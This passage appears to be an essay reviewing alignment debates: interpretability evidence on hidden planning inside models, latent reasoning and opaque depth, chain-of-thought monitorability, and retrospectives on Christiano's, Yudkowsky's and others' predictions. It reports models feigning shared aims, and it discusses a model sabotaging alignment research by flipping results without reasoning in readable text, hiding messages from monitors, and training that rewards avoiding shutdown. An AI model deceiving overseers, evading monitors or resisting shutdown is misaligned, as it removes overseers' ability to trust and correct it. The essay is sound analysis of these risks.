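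The same tool revealed that models can reason through several steps without writing them out. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" was active internally, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps changed the answer as intended in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is serial reasoning within one pass, but it isn't search, because the model follows only one line of calculation and has no alternatives to select from.

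A test with two options comes closer to showing search. The model was told that the last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and was asked to repeat that choice or switch. The lens showed words for the appropriate strategy, and swapping them reversed the decision. But the prompt supplied both the options and the outcome, and the experiment showed only which strategy the network had settled on, not how it compared the two options. It doesn't demonstrate search in pursuit of the model's own objective either.

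Game-playing networks offer some of the best evidence for hidden look-ahead. Researchers studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, without its tree search and found that it represents good moves two turns ahead and uses them to choose the current one. But it may follow only one line of play without comparing several, so the finding falls short of the definition. Other researchers found planned routes inside a network that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and could change its behavior by altering those routes. This network also appears to revise its plans, which makes it the closest match to the definition, although finding stored routes does not show that it has an objective for ranking them.

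Gurnee and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that models rely on the steps they write. They suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each position, across a range of layers. In the strongest version, the model's accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was using its written text to store what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

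The lens detects only ideas that fit into a single token, and the patterns it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. The rest of the variation seems to matter less for this kind of reasoning, but the lens could still miss a search there.

### Reasoning without words

Developers could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. A model can feed its last layer's output straight back in as a list of numbers instead of turning it into a token. Researchers call this *latent reasoning*, and Meta's experimental COCONUT works this way. It removes the token bottleneck that makes long thoughts readable. A *looped transformer* does something similar on a smaller scale by running the same layers several times before it outputs a token.

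For the 60-layer model above, the rules in Sheffield and colleagues give roughly these depths:

| How the model reasons | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|
| Answers at once | 4,920 steps |
| Writes 1,000 tokens first | 4,920 steps |
| Runs all its layers twice for each token | 9,840 steps |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps | 4,920,000 steps |

Using 60 layers twice gives a model about the same depth as using 120 layers once, so looping doesn't necessarily make it more opaque than competing models. The concern is that developers can add loops more easily than layers.

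The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a draft of its text over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, but 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, even if later training has garbled it. A low depth therefore limits hidden reasoning only as long as the text makes sense.

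Open models have stayed fairly shallow so far. None that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly for years. Developers have mostly made reasoning longer by letting models write more.

Readable text hasn't become steadily more informative, though. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture may have contributed, but they also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that Pachocki expected monitoring might become harder anyway, for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". If he is right, keeping models shallow won't be enough to keep them monitorable.

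### How the three claims hold up

The claim that advanced systems select among candidates has held up best. Reasoning models try several approaches and keep what works, and training on outcomes encourages this. But the standard for what works usually comes from the task. The experiments on rhymes, spiders and chess moves found pieces of planning, but none found a lasting goal that the network uses to rank its options. Models have sometimes acted as if they shared their developers' aims while pursuing others, which resembles the deception Hubinger and colleagues worried about in 2019. Korbak and colleagues note that this behavior was often visible in the chain of thought, though the 2019 argument had given little reason to look there.

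The old picture of planning as hidden search fits short thoughts better than long ones. Without writing out its reasoning, a current model can do work that takes a person a few minutes, but it needs the written text for anything that takes a much longer series of steps. If the length of math task that models can do without written reasoning kept doubling every nine months, it would go from 3.5 minutes of human work to 56 minutes in three years, which would leave room for much more hidden planning than a rhyme requires.

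Of the three claims, unreadability describes today's models least accurately, since much of their long reasoning is in ordinary language and researchers can now read fragments of the rest. It is also the claim that developers could most easily make true, by switching to latent reasoning or by training that makes the text less informative. An overseer would have to test for less informative text after the change happened, but could foresee a switch to latent reasoning, because anyone who knows a model's design and how its developers intend to train and run it can calculate its opaque depth before training begins.

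## What do the participants now say they got right and wrong?

Christiano's account of his own record is one of the most detailed. He wrote it after Matthew Barnett, who often debated AI risk on LessWrong, had criticized alignment researchers' predictions in broad terms. This was in December 2023, the year before OpenAI released o1. Christiano thought his record was somewhat better than most, but admitted that he was probably biased in reading his own old posts.

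He had expected AI systems to predict what people would approve of long before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thought his biggest mistake about language-model agents was overestimating the value of splitting up tasks compared with using a single chain of thought. Elaborate amplification schemes therefore looked harder, since they would need much smarter models than he had assumed, "if they even make sense at all". They also looked less necessary, because ordinary chain of thought had kept making models more capable for longer than he expected.

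Of his changes of mind, he considered the one about reinforcement learning most relevant to alignment. In 2018 and 2019 he mainly pictured something like AlphaStar or AlphaZero, with reinforcement learning using the large majority of the computing power. By 2023 developers were using relatively little reinforcement learning, and he wrote that he had been wrong. He still feared it and thought it might well become more important.

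Christiano also looked up forecasts he had shared in the fall of 2018. He had given a 7.5% chance that by 2028 developers would reach transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) by training on tasks of under 5,000 words with human feedback or other easily obtained signals. He had given another 7.5% chance that such training would produce smart enough models by 2028 but companies would need five to ten more years to put them to use. He thought these numbers had held up reasonably well and were probably higher than almost anyone in machine learning would have given.

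About a year later, a reader asked him whether reasoning models meant he hadn't been so wrong about reinforcement learning after all. They seem to support part of his old view, especially the AlphaStar half, since they also start by imitating people and then improve through reinforcement learning. But neither AlphaStar nor AlphaZero wrote out its thoughts, so even someone who correctly expected reinforcement learning to return could have failed to predict that models would reason in words.

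### Understanding values and caring about them

Barnett had already started a longer argument in October 2023, when he asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) whether GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He stressed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He focused on what MIRI called *value identification*, the problem of obtaining an explicit function that scores outcomes roughly as people would.

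GPT-4 gives sensible answers to most ethical questions in readable text. Barnett argued that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate value function. This wouldn't make an AI care about the answers, but he thought MIRI had described both specifying values and making an AI care about them as hard. In 2016, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

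Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Human values contain a lot of detail, which makes them harder to put into the preferences. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that you could also find out what is good by dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers, but nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem.

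MIRI's older documents support both sides to some extent. Its technical agenda argued that a system able to work out its operators' intentions would still have to be built to pursue them, so Yudkowsky's distinction predates GPT-4. But the agenda also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out those intentions in machine-readable form, and proposed that systems learn them from data. Barnett therefore seems right that MIRI expected difficulty in specifying intentions too. It's less clear that GPT-4 removes that difficulty. An October 2023 newsletter, *AI 33 cool new interpretability paper*, objected that the model had learned which answers people rate highly, and that those ratings could be a poor guide once a much stronger system searched for outcomes that score well on them.

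A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated his main point as a claim about behavior. Around 2015, he recalled, people on LessWrong often imagined an AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

### A proposal to make models think out loud

In the comments on Barnett's post, Gallabytes said Yudkowsky had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only around the time it became superintelligent. Bensinger denied that this had been a major part of MIRI's case, and asked how, concretely, good language ability would help people handle a superintelligence that was, say, eight years away. Gallabytes suggested using text as a bottleneck, which would force a system to reason in words that people could read. Gallabytes expected such systems to compete with other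 designs, and often beat them, because language is so rich.

Bensinger asked whether this was supposed to solve a major part of the problem. He cited the Visible Thoughts Project as proof that MIRI took such ideas seriously, but said that considering a research direction worth trying is different from expecting a breakthrough. He thought the main difficulty was reliably aiming a superintelligence at any chosen goal, and that choosing the right goal was a smaller problem.

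The two were partly answering different questions. Gallabytes's forecast was about competence, and it has held up very well. Bensinger's doubt was about safety, which the success of reasoning models doesn't settle.

In the same thread, Yudkowsky called AI's arrival through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque. He considered language models a small update in favor, because people might find a way to give human sentences an "inextricable role at the center of thought", though he warned that this would take some clever trick. "Inextricable" is a demanding standard, because a model could write sensible notes while doing the important reasoning elsewhere.

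Another commenter disputed the premise, arguing that neural networks are white boxes because developers can read and change every number in them. Someone replied that access to the numbers is different from understanding how they produce an answer. This reply seems correct.

Yudkowsky's other remarks that month help explain why he considered the good news small. *AI 33 cool new interpretability paper* quotes him on a new method for finding concepts inside networks. He said he had expected one unit of progress and got two, with 998 remaining. He also said that developers who notice their AI thinking about killing everyone will be tempted to train against the warning signal until they no longer see any bad thoughts, because a competitor may go ahead if they stop.

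By Yudkowsky's standard, the small update should have grown since 2023, because current models seem to need written text to carry out long chains of reasoning.

### Three charges that people run together

Critics who say the older writers were wrong may mean that those writers made a false prediction, failed to predict something, or had a theory about a different kind of system. Each criticism requires different evidence.

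Events had contradicted Christiano's expectations about task decomposition and reinforcement learning, at least as of 2023, and he admitted both errors. Critics who say Yudkowsky also made a false prediction often cite a 2010 exchange in which he answered "Well said" to someone else's claim that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general.

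A defender pointed out that the 2010 comment also compared the gap to the few decades between computers making their first legal chess move and beating grandmasters. On that reading, the forecast could still come true. But that reading fits poorly with "modestly harder", and Christiano's complaint was mainly about the order of events. He wrote that Yudkowsky had apparently not even expected AI systems to talk before they showed potentially catastrophic misalignment, and that useful research assistants had arrived much earlier than a reader of Yudkowsky's work would have guessed. Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was right about many things that would matter for a sufficiently powerful system.

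In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky neither predicted written reasoning nor ruled it out, so it counts mostly as a missing prediction. A missing prediction is less damaging than a false one, but it limits how much credit a theory deserves as a guide to what advanced AI will look like. In a more recent discussion, one commenter argued similarly that anyone whose views had stayed the same for three years must already have expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and also that models trained this way would mostly not hide messages in the text. The commenter hadn't foreseen all of this either.

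The defense that a theory was about something else is most convincing when its proponents said so at the time. MIRI did say early on that a superintelligence would understand what people want, so GPT-4's understanding doesn't refute its argument. But if the theory concerns only superintelligence, the faults of today's models can't do much to confirm it either.

A similar dispute followed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them, and so can't choose the values that result. One reviewer objected that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft an AI by hand. The reviewer asked why the book spends so much time on how current systems work if the danger lies in the nature of superintelligence.

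A defender replied that the book contains two arguments. The older one is that a system which learns to think better may end up with different goals, however carefully people designed it. The newer one is that training may produce goals nobody intended from the start. Either would be enough for disaster, and the defender said the second had made Yudkowsky more pessimistic.

This reply is coherent and answers the charge that nothing had changed. It also makes facts about current systems relevant to the newer argument. If Yudkowsky and Soares can count opaque training as evidence of danger, they must also count readable reasoning as some evidence against it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged with his small update in 2023.

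Another critic, a programmer who had worked near machine learning since the 1990s, accused MIRI of nearly the opposite error. He thought its mathematical papers of the 2010s reflected the hope that the inner workings of intelligence could be made mostly legible, as did Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from logical rules. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc for years, and the programmer accepted the correction. But he still thought that any system that can handle images or speech must contain large tables of numbers that nobody can read.

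### How much to change one's mind

Recent assessments disagree less about current models than about what those models imply for their successors. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, says its author's estimate of the risk has fallen over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. It uses Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster as a baseline and argues that some of the older concerns don't apply to language models.

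The essay estimates that AI safety has received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work so far, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and more than three million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. These figures are rough, and many came from chatbots. The author guesses that the work on alignment is 10% to 20% done and probably won't be finished in time.

Hubinger also thinks that current models are quite well aligned, but he expects the problem to get much harder. When he set out his reasons, a critic answered that pessimists before 2020 had wrongly expected artificial intelligence to look like ruthless optimization, when what developers built looks more like a multitude of people. The critic credited Hubinger with predicting early that models trained only to predict text were unlikely to be mesa-optimizers. Hubinger replied that he was concerned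 about the next stage, in which developers train models very heavily with reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

They disagreed about written reasoning as well. The critic argued that several safeguards together make the risk much smaller, and included monitors that read the chain of thought among them. Hubinger accepted that these monitors help when a model has to write something down to solve a problem. But he worried about a model that sabotages research into how to align its successor, which might take no more than flipping the sign on a few results. A model could do that without reasoning about it in the text.

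Another researcher thought it was "pretty wild" to conclude that a technique wouldn't be very useful just because an AI could get around it. A model can do much less sabotage if it must keep the sabotage out of its written reasoning. Someone else added that if other people cross-check the research, the model would need to reason a good deal to avoid getting caught. The sign-flipping example is plausible, but it seems to assume that colleagues don't check the work carefully.

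In the discussion about whose views should have changed, one participant said that predictions from 2022 that models would hide their reasoning in code had held up poorly, and that good behavior had mostly persisted as models went from about 100 serial steps of reasoning to millions. The participant considered this about one bit of evidence for a hopeful outcome, which doubles the odds. Someone who had given that outcome a 10% chance would raise it to about 18%.

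The researcher who defended chain-of-thought monitoring against Hubinger was optimistic about it only if very powerful AI arrived soon. Over a longer period, they expected chains of thought to become extremely hard to read or to disappear.
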